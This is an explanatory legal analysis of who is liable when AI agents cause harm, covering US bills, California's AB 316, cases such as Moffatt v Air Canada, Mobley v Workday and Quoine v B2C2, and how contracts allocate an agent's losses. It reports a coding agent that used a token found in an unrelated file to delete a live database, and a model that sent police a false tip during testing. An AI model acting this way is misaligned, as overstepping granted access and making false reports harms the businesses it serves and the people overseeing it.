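The AI LEAD Act treats every AI system as a product. Its definition includes software that makes or assists decisions using "algorithmic or computational methods", whether static or dynamic, so it might even cover the retailer's old reordering program. Under the Act, a system's design includes its "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer would find it hard to argue that an agent's surprising conduct was not part of its design.

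A developer would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, and for selling a product that is unreasonably dangerous. To prove a design defective, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. One obvious alternative would be to check the robot's instructions against the order.

The retailer, as deployer, would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the agent or intentionally misusing it. A change is not a substantial modification if the vendor authorised it or should have anticipated it, or if it only reduces a risk. If the vendor is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the retailer may also be held liable in its place, and can then try to recover the money from the vendor. If the vendor is in court and able to pay, and the retailer has neither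 substantially modified nor intentionally misused the agent, the court must dismiss the retailer from the case on request.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* argues that AI companies often put speed to market ahead of safety. Making developers liable would give them a reason to change. The stand-in rule is a sensible addition because it puts the risk of a vendor's bankruptcy on the business that chose the vendor rather than on the person the product hurt.

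But under the rule, a retailer's liability may also depend on whether its vendor is solvent. A retailer that supervised its agent well could have to pay the visitor because its vendor was insolvent, while a careless retailer with a solvent vendor could be dismissed from the case under the bill. The visitor might still sue the careless retailer under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* raises a different objection, that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law.

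The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Unlike the EU directive, the bill counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm and has a heading on "harm to business or consumer", which seems to cover the retailer's 9,900 units. But the section on who may sue lists only government attorneys, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill's definition of a "person" mentions individuals and corporations separately, so a court could easily conclude that a company cannot sue. The retailer would then have to rely on its contract with the vendor, although a shopkeeper trading in her own name could sue over the surplus stock.

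## Can a defendant say the AI acted on its own?

In Matthias's example, the lift manufacturer could tell the stranded executive that the lift had made its own decision. A company sued because its AI agent rejected an applicant might argue the same in court. It could say that neither its engineers nor the customer told the agent to reject that applicant, so the harm was the agent's independent act.

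Negligence law has a more credible version of this argument. A later act by someone else can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, if the act was independent and hard to foresee. A gardener who leaves a shed unlocked is not usually liable when a stranger takes an axe from it and attacks a neighbour. If the law treated an AI agent like the stranger, both its developer and its user might escape liability. The victim could not sue the agent either, because it is not a legal person and has no money.

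### What California's law bars

California ruled out this defence from January 2026 with a short addition to its Civil Code, usually called AB 316 after its bill number. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell said she wrote the bill because AI had coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide.

*Civil Code section 1714.46*, in Public.Law's copy, defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. This is nearly the OECD's 2023 wording, without the list of outputs or the mention of adaptiveness. The retailer's office agent meets the definition, but its old reordering program probably doesn't. That difference matters much less here than under the AI Act, because a judge would not need a special statute to reject a shop's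 argument that a fixed-rule program had ordered 10,000 units "autonomously".

AB 316 applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. It has no exception for personal use, so it covers the man who runs an agent at home for his own letters, whom the EU AI Act leaves out. It probably also covers the HR employee who approved 240 rejections, since she used the agent at work. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) reproduces the version that Krell introduced in January 2025, which would have covered only defendants who developed or used the AI. Under that version, a firm that retrained someone else's model and passed it on could have argued that it had done neither.

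None of these defendants may assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right given how much the law leaves unchanged.

### What the law still allows

The bill as introduced did not mention other defences. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis for legislators, Senate floor amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remain available. Under the final text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still raise any other defence, including by presenting evidence about causation or foreseeability. The defendant may also present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

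The vendor may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and much the same evidence would support both arguments. Matthias's lift manufacturer could make a version of its case in California. It would have to persuade a jury that the behaviour was unforeseeable, which is difficult for a company whose selling point is that its product can act without instructions. Under the forbidden defence, the company would only have had to show that the agent acted independently.

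The words "person or entity" may matter more. In a California negligence case, a jury divides fault by percentages, and each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose the warehouse visitor sued there, and the jury put 30% of the fault on the retailer, 20% on the vendor and 50% on the agent. He would lose half of that compensation, because nobody can collect from an agent. Software is neither a person nor an entity in the ordinary legal sense, so under AB 316 the jury should divide all the fault among people and organisations.

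The law does not tell the jury how to divide responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real incident that shows how much room this leaves for argument. In April 2026, a coding agent made by Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent hit a problem with its login credentials and set out to fix it. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, it came across a token for PocketOS's cloud provider. With that token, it deleted the storage holding the live database.

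If a car rental business sued in California over lost bookings, AB 316 would prevent PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from arguing in their defence that the agent acted on its own. PocketOS could still blame Cursor and Anthropic for building an agent that would use a token it happened to find, and they could blame PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could read it. AB 316 favours neither argument. Because it only removes a defence, the rental business would still have to prove that at least one of the companies was careless.

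### The airline and its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that he could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but Air Canada's staff later told him that he couldn't. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal for small claims, which issued its decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

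In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people, as it would be for any other page. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal replied that customers need not check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

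The case is weak evidence that companies are legally responsible for what their AI does, though people often cite it as proof. The tribunal is not a court, and its decisions bind only the parties. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to consider whether a system that learns or plans should be treated differently from a web page. The airline said it would comply and considered the matter closed, so no higher court will examine the reasoning.

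Air Canada's argument would also have failed even if the chatbot had been its agent in the legal sense, because the airline would normally have been bound by what the chatbot said in the course of its job.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person or company, such as an estate agent, that acts on behalf of another, called the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. The principal is generally responsible for what the agent does within its authority, and the agent can also be liable for wrongs it commits. An AI agent is an agent only in the computing sense, because software is not a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

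The software called "the agent" at the retailer is not legally anyone's agent. The HR employee is a legal agent, and the vendor might be one too. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on when a vendor counts as an agent.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. Chang (2026) writes in *Algorithm as Agent* that the rejections often arrived within minutes, and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law mainly binds employers and employment agencies, but it also covers an employer's "agent".

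The federal court in northern California ruled on this in July 2024. It decided that Workday was not an employment agency because, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates and moving them forward. The idea dates back to at least 1984, when an appeals court ruled that a third party counts as an employer if it has been given control over traditional rights "such as hiring or firing" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024).

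This theory treats Workday, the company, as the legal agent, but it depends on how much Workday's software decides. A firm that sells spreadsheets does not become an employer's agent when someone uses one to sort applicants, because the employer still decides whom to reject. The more the software decides by itself, the easier it is to argue that the employer handed the job over. Workday therefore has a strong reason to describe its product as a tool that customers control, since a vendor that argued "the AI decided on its own" would strengthen the case against itself.

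One objection is that calling the vendor an agent stretches the concept. Agency assumes that the principal can give instructions and the agent can follow them, but a vendor may do the work an employer delegates without ever seeing the individual applications or knowing what the employer is looking for. The answer is probably that the vendor gave its instructions in advance, when it designed and trained the system, and that requiring a human recruiter at the vendor would let companies avoid the law by automating.

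The case has grown since then, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. They had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a notice from Mobley's lawyers. The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint later in March. A ruling in June 2026 let them continue with disability claims based on indirect signals such as gaps in employment, the law firm FMG Law reports.

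ASE, an association of employers, warns that the June ruling could expose a vendor based in California to that state's discrimination law for hiring anywhere in the country, even when the employer is not subject to it. It thinks an appeals court might overturn this. The ruling on agency is also provisional, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Mobley must still prove that employers delegated their decisions.

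### Google's summaries in Munich

A German court has since had to decide who is responsible for an AI system's words. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the short written answers above its search results, falsely connected two publishing companies with scams. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating the false claims. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the decision as the first to hold Google directly responsible for defamation in this feature.

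In Germany, a search engine that lists other people's pages usually becomes liable for unlawful content only after someone notifies it. The court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI summaries. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries use their own wording, that they included claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google also argued that users should check the answers themselves, but the court rejected that too, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

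Unlike Air Canada, Google argued that its system reflected what other people had put on the web. That argument failed because of the system's independence. The software had composed something new, so no outside author was responsible for it, and Google was the only candidate left. As in *Mobley*, the software's greater autonomy made the company behind it more responsible.

The court's reasoning about free speech is harder to accept. Security Management reports that the court denied the summaries free speech protection because an algorithm produced them. The summaries therefore count as Google's own statements when they harm somebody, but not when Google wants to defend them as free speech. That may work for false statements of fact, which get little protection anyway. It would be awkward if a summary gave a harsh but fair opinion of a publisher.

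The ruling is an interim injunction, an emergency order before a full trial. It doesn't award damages, but each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual, which is a reason to expect a higher court to examine that theory closely. Google said it would appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

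### What British regulators expect

British regulators hold that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the authorities for competition, finance, data protection and communications, published a joint statement on 30 October 2026, before many agents were available to consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers, and DRCF (2026) describes the letter as setting out what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market.

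Eight days later Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK. The same day, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, said the rules on misleading customers and on unfair terms apply to Muse as they do to any other product (CMA, 2026).

Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, states more bluntly that a business is responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds therefore cannot send its customers to the vendor. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Customers may still struggle to complain. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* notes that an agent's decision can be difficult to contest when nobody can see how the agent reached it.

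The comparison with employees works for consumer law, which the authority enforces against businesses directly, but not for negligence. If a human stock clerk carelessly sends a robot into a visitor, English law makes the employer liable for the clerk's wrong, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so if the office agent sends the same instruction, the visitor has to show that someone at the retailer or another company was careless, or that a product was defective. Replacing the clerk with an agent can therefore make the visitor's claim harder to prove, even though nobody accepts "the agent did it" as a defence.

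### Lawsuits or new rules in Washington

The Trump administration relies on liability to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on whether existing law can hold them liable. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

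Weil's statement is probably too broad if it includes every civil claim, since a company that gave an agent hacking tools and no limits could well be negligent. It is more persuasive about crimes and about statutes that require intent. AB 316 would not help a claimant there, because it bars a defence and the claimant would still have to prove intent.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa takes this to mean that responsibility will fall on whoever wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. Those may be three different companies, so Ferguson's position resembles AB 316 in that it rules out the agent as a responsible party but doesn't rule out anyone else.

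The White House has relied on more than lawsuits. In October, its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing. The force said it would not tolerate delay.

Several members of Congress want to change the law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used a hearing on 30 September to call for new rules, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be judged on whether they had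 put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This would address the gap Weil describes, because prosecutors and victims could focus on the missing limits without having to find anyone who intended the break-in.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in early October. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. It would help victims more than Hawley and Murphy's proposal, but it also places more responsibility on the developer, which is harder to justify when the business using the agent removed the safeguards. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, which includes product liability rules, is also still pending.

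A different federal proposal could undo some of what California has done. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. If Congress passed the draft, an AI lab would probably argue that AB 316 is such a law. A retailer that only used an agent would have a weaker case, because using a system is not developing it. The administration would also have to decide how much state law to displace, since it prefers to use lawsuits to keep developers careful and most American injury claims depend on state law.

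### Should the AI itself be liable?

A legislature could accept that the AI acted on its own and still get the victim paid by making the AI a legal person. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and be sued. It doesn't need a mind, since companies are legal persons too.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that legal personality was unnecessary, because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

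The main worry is that the legal person would have too little money to compensate victims. An agent has only the money someone gives it, so a vendor could put each risky agent into its own legal person with £1,000 in the bank and leave victims to sue that. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability in this way. It is also hard to say what the person would be, because the lab's model runs in thousands of products at once, the vendor changes the agent every few weeks, and the retailer has its own copy with its own permissions.

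A better argument for legal personhood than the comparison with companies is that it could give injured people a claim they may otherwise lack. If every company was careful, the warehouse visitor may have no claim in negligence for an agent's mistake, though he would have one for a clerk's. If the agent were a legal person with compulsory insurance, he could sue it directly. He would have to show that it did something a careful person would not have done, but the vendor, the lab and the retailer would settle among themselves who pays the premiums.

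The gap is real, but legal personhood is an unnecessarily complicated way to close it. A legislature could make the retailer liable for an AI agent's mistakes as if a clerk had made them. Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars already gets crash victims paid without making the car a legal person. In both arrangements the money comes from the businesses that profit from the machine, whereas making the machine a separate legal person would mostly limit how much those businesses could lose.

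The case for legal personhood is strongest for an agent that nobody owns, such as one that pays for its own computing with cryptocurrency after its creator has vanished. No business would then be there to answer for it. Even so, a court would need power over the agent's money more than it would need to recognise the agent as a person. Courts already seize ships and sell them to pay claims without giving ships the rights of a person.

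### The rejected applicant sues both companies

Suppose the rejected applicant is 56 and lives in California, and the agent's logs show that it rejected nearly everyone over 50. She sues the retailer and the vendor for age discrimination.

The retailer might say that it never asked the agent to consider age, and that the agent learned the pattern from old hiring records. AB 316 bars this defence, which would have been weak anyway because she can base her claim on the effect of a hiring practice without showing that anyone intended to discriminate. The retailer can still argue that its criteria were necessary for the job, or that the statistics are misleading.

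The retailer gains little by pointing to the employee who clicked "approve". If she made the decision, the retailer is responsible because she works for it. It is also responsible if the agent effectively made the decision, because the retailer chose to hire that way.

To hold the vendor liable under the theory in *Mobley*, the applicant would need to show that the retailer had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to the vendor. The vendor would reply that its product only drafted rejections and that an employee of the retailer approved every one. That would be a strong reply if the employee had read the applications and sometimes overruled the agent. But she approved 240 drafts in two hours without changing any, so a court could reasonably find that the retailer had handed over the decision in practice.

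The vendor could then argue that it designed the product for careful review and that the retailer's two-hour limit prevented this. AB 316 allows the argument because it concerns another company's fault. It may persuade a court that the retailer should bear most of the loss, but it doesn't explain why the agent rejected people over 50, and the vendor is best placed to answer that.

Europe has no equivalent of AB 316, but she would hardly need one against the retailer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker*, a 1990 case about a pregnant job applicant, that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on proof of fault, and the same reasoning would probably apply to age. A claim against the vendor would be less certain. Britain's Equality Act can make an employer's agent liable along with the employer, but no British court appears to have decided whether a company that supplies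 hiring software counts as an agent.

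## How do contracts assign an agent's acts and losses?

Almost none of the laws on AI or product safety cover the retailer's 9,900 surplus units. The wholesaler has delivered the goods and wants its money. Contract law and the retailer's agreement with the wholesaler mainly determine whether the retailer must pay. If it must, its contract with the vendor of the office agent determines whether it can recover the money.

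### Does the order bind the retailer?

A contract normally needs two parties who meant to make one. Nobody at the retailer meant to buy 10,000 units, and nobody there knew about the order until it arrived.

American law dealt with this problem long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer.

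The definition covers the office agent and would also cover the retailer's old reordering program. One of the official examples is a computer that orders goods when stock figures reach a set level. The order counts as the act of whoever uses the computer. Two electronic agents can make a contract with each other without any human knowing about it, because the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machines.

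The official comments call an electronic agent a tool with no will of its own. The drafters foresaw programs that would "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly, but they did not explain what should change. Courts have a good reason to keep the basic rule that users are bound by their agents' orders, because no wholesaler could safely sell to an agent if autonomy released the user.

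The Act also lets an individual cancel an order if she made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to correct it. The comments give the example of a buyer who wants 100 widgets but types 1,000. To cancel, she must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them.

This rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's machine. It does not help the retailer, because the retailer's own agent made the mistake. It also does not let shoppers undo purchases made by their own agents, although Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a think tank's article on shopping agents, gives the impression that it does. The comments treat an electronic agent's own mistake as a "system error" and mostly leave it to the ordinary law of mistake.

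There is one exception. Suppose the retailer and the wholesaler had agreed that the wholesaler would phone to confirm any order above 1,000 units. If the wholesaler skipped the call, the retailer could probably cancel.

Without such an agreement, the retailer's best argument is that the wholesaler had reason to know about the mistake. If the wholesaler had sold the retailer 100 units a month for three years, it would find that hard to deny. The wholesaler could reply that a business that lets software place orders of any size has accepted the risk of a mistaken order.

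### An optional rule for unexpected orders

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. It defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, whether or not the system always gives the same response to the same input.

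The Model Law's definition differs slightly from the American one, which depends on how someone uses the program. If an employee approved every order, the office agent would not be an electronic agent under the American definition. It would probably still be an automated system under the Model Law, because it could place orders without her approval. The difference hardly matters to the wholesaler, since the employee's approval would bind the retailer anyway.

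Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The retailer put the agent to work, told it what to buy and stood to profit from the stock. The order is therefore the retailer's, even though the vendor designed and hosts the agent, and even if the result was unexpected.

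Article 7 only links an action to a person. It does not determine who finally bears the loss or change the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system, so the retailer keeps any claim it has against the vendor.

Under Article 8, which countries can choose to omit, the wholesaler cannot rely on the order if the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew or should have known that the retailer did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

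UNCITRAL's guide considers the particular action in its circumstances, so it doesn't seem enough for the wholesaler to argue that everyone expects language models to make mistakes. A retailer can know that its agent sometimes errs without expecting it to buy 10,000 units on a Tuesday night. The condition about the wholesaler's knowledge is harder to meet. The wholesaler should have noticed the error if the retailer had always bought 100 units, but it probably had no reason to if this was the retailer's first order or if many shops of its size buy 10,000.

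Even when Article 8 stops the wholesaler from relying on the order, it doesn't clearly turn the order into one for 100 units, and it doesn't specify who pays to send the goods back.

The drafters disagreed over whether Article 8 was needed. Some feared it would interfere with national contract law and create separate rules for contracts made by machines. This worry is reasonable, but the Singapore courts' experience suggests that the ordinary rules are hard to adapt to such contracts.

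Countries can also modernise their law without dealing with this problem. In May 2026, Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* replaced the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system", which at least avoids confusion with legal agents. The Act confirms that contracts made without human review can be valid and lets people withdraw their own typing errors, but it adds no rule for a machine's unexpected order.

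### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on mistakes by trading software is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program then stopped placing normal orders, and the list of offers on the exchange gradually emptied.

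Six days later, Quoine's software wrongly flagged two customers as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for them at the best price available. The only offers left came from another trader, B2C2, at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

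B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price so that the program could keep running when it had too little market data. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

Courts can easily handle this kind of argument when people negotiate. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer must have realised the mistake, so he could not hold the sellers to that price. The argument is harder to apply to B2C2, because nobody there saw the trades until they were over.

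The majority in Singapore therefore looked at what the programmer knew. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so the judges reasoned that a program's behaviour reflects its programmer's choices. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or others running the program learned before the trades. Boonen had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unusual market conditions and had not foreseen Quoine's failure, so the contracts stood.

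The majority also doubted that the customers had made the right kind of mistake. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but they had not misunderstood a term of the contract.

Jonathan Mance dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he thought the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning what had happened. Boonen's email to Quoine the morning after the trades, about a "major" database breakdown, supported Mance's view. The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew when the contracts were made.

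The majority's test favours the wholesaler in the case of the surplus stock. If the wholesaler's software accepted the order overnight, the retailer would have to show that the people behind that software knew, or should have known, that such orders came only from mistakes, and that they set out to profit from them. Few wholesalers write order forms for that purpose. The retailer would have a much stronger case if a sales clerk had seen the order, guessed that it was wrong and accepted it without saying so.

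The retailer would also have to show a mistake about a term of the contract, and quantity is one. But nobody at the retailer had any belief about this order, only a general belief that the agent would buy sensible amounts. A court could call that an assumption about how software would work, like the customers' assumption in *Quoine*. The retailer would reply that the programs in *Quoine* did what their programmers intended, while the office agent did not.

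### When no programmer wrote the rule

The programmer test works only if a programmer chose how the software would respond. Suppose the wholesaler also uses an agent built on a language model. The agent writes in its log: "Order is 100 times the usual size, probably an error. Accepting." Engineers at an AI lab trained the model, another company wrote the agent's standing instructions, and the wholesaler told the agent to increase sales. None of them decided how the agent should treat suspicious orders.

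The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the decision, discusses whose state of mind should count when a company contracts through AI without fixed responses.

The important question is whether a person wrote the rule that the software applied. Boonen typed in the price of 10 bitcoin, but nobody typed in a rule for accepting the 10,000 units. The distinction between deterministic and non-deterministic software does not quite capture this difference, because an engineer can configure some language models to give the same answer every time without anyone having chosen that answer.

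A court could look at what the lab's engineers knew, but they have never heard of the wholesaler. It could look at what the wholesaler's managers knew, since they started the agent, but this would reward them for not reading its logs. It could also treat what the log records as the wholesaler's knowledge, much as the law often attributes a human employee's knowledge to a company. This last option is attractive here, but an agent's written reasoning may not match what produced its decision, and another agent might not leave any written reasoning.

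Mance's test avoids the problem because it does not require anyone to find a programmer. A reasonable wholesaler who saw an order 100 times the usual size would suspect a mistake, whatever its software did. Article 8 of the Model Law works in much the same way. The majority objected that parties who choose automatic trading give up the chance to review each contract, and could have bargained for a right to cancel. That is a good argument between professional traders who have signed an exchange's rules, but a weaker one for a shop and a wholesaler that have only connected their software.

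| | Does the order bind the retailer? | When could the retailer escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| US model Act | Yes, because its electronic agent placed the order | Usually under the ordinary law of mistake, for instance if the wholesaler had reason to know |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | Yes, because it used the automated system | If the country enacted Article 8 and both its conditions are met, or under other contract law |
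| Majority in *Quoine* | Yes, unless a legally relevant mistake undoes the contract | If people behind the wholesaler's software knew about this kind of mistake, or should have known and exploited it |

### What counts as "unexpected"

The retailer and the wholesaler could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what happens when an agent misbehaves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses that businesses could use. It is a May 2026 draft prepared for the European Law Institute with UNCITRAL's collaboration, and the institute had not approved it.

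The draft gives three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and each would treat the order differently:

- **Outside the contract's limits.** An action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The order qualifies if the contract limits orders to 500 units, but may not if the contract only mentions "buying stock".
- **Outside reasonable expectations.** An action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the kind of system and its permitted purposes. The retailer and the wholesaler would argue about how reliable language models are.
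- **Outside the user's settings.** An action is unexpected if it deviates from parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The order qualifies if the retailer told its agent to buy 100 units, even if the wholesaler could not see that instruction.

The contract's limits seem the fairest choice, because both companies know them before anything goes wrong. The user's settings favour the retailer too much unless the retailer has to share them.

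The draft also lets the parties define an "eligible automated system", for instance by listing approved products or setting technical requirements. In one version, a company that uses anything else must accept the legal effects and reimburse the other side's losses. An optional sentence also stops that company from claiming that an outcome was unexpected. If a list of products named a particular version of the office agent and the vendor replaced that version overnight, the retailer could have to reimburse losses because of a change it never noticed. A list of required functions, such as a working cap on orders, would be safer for the retailer.

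### What the vendor's terms leave with the customer

If the order stands, the retailer will want the vendor to pay, but the vendor's terms were probably written to prevent this.

The terms that big AI companies used in 2024 and 2025 show the usual pattern, although companies revise them often. OpenAI's terms for individual users in December 2024 made the user responsible for both what they provided ("Input") and what the service returned ("Output"). The user also had to check output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate.

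Those definitions suit a chatbot, whose user can read an answer before acting on it, but an agent can place an order before the user has reviewed it. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms addressed this by adding a separate category, "Actions", for what the software does on a user's behalf. The terms made the user responsible for Actions too, and warned that Actions might go wrong or differ from what the user had intended. The new category describes agents better, but it does not move any of the risk to Anthropic.

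In the companies' business terms, the "customer" is the organisation that signs, and it is generally responsible for whatever happens under its account. An employee who supervises the agent is not a party to the contract. Both companies capped most of their liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded indirect losses. They promised to defend customers against claims that their services infringed intellectual property. That indemnity is valuable to a publisher, but it does not cover a shop's losses from excess stock.

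If the retailer's vendor copied these terms and charged £500 a month for the agent, its liability could not exceed £6,000. If the surplus units cost £20 each, the retailer would lose £198,000 before reselling any of them. The vendor could probably recover only a limited amount from the AI lab because, as the lab's customer, it has accepted the lab's cap. Since each company limits what it owes its customer, most of the loss stays with the retailer.

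Future of Privacy Forum found that providers of shopping agents also disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and shops. The providers combine these disclaimers with confirmation prompts, purchase limits and logs of the agent's actions. A retailer choosing between vendors should care more about the purchase limit than the liability wording, because the contract would cover only about 3% of a loss that a £200 limit would have prevented.

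### Limits on the vendor's terms

Courts do not always enforce such caps. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that trades on its own standard terms can rely on a liability cap only if the cap is reasonable. It can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

The surplus stock example resembles *St Albans v ICL*, an English case from the 1990s. ICL's software overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000, far less than the council had lost. The courts refused to apply the limit, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. The retailer could use the same argument against a large vendor. A small vendor that offered a higher limit for a higher price would have a better defence.

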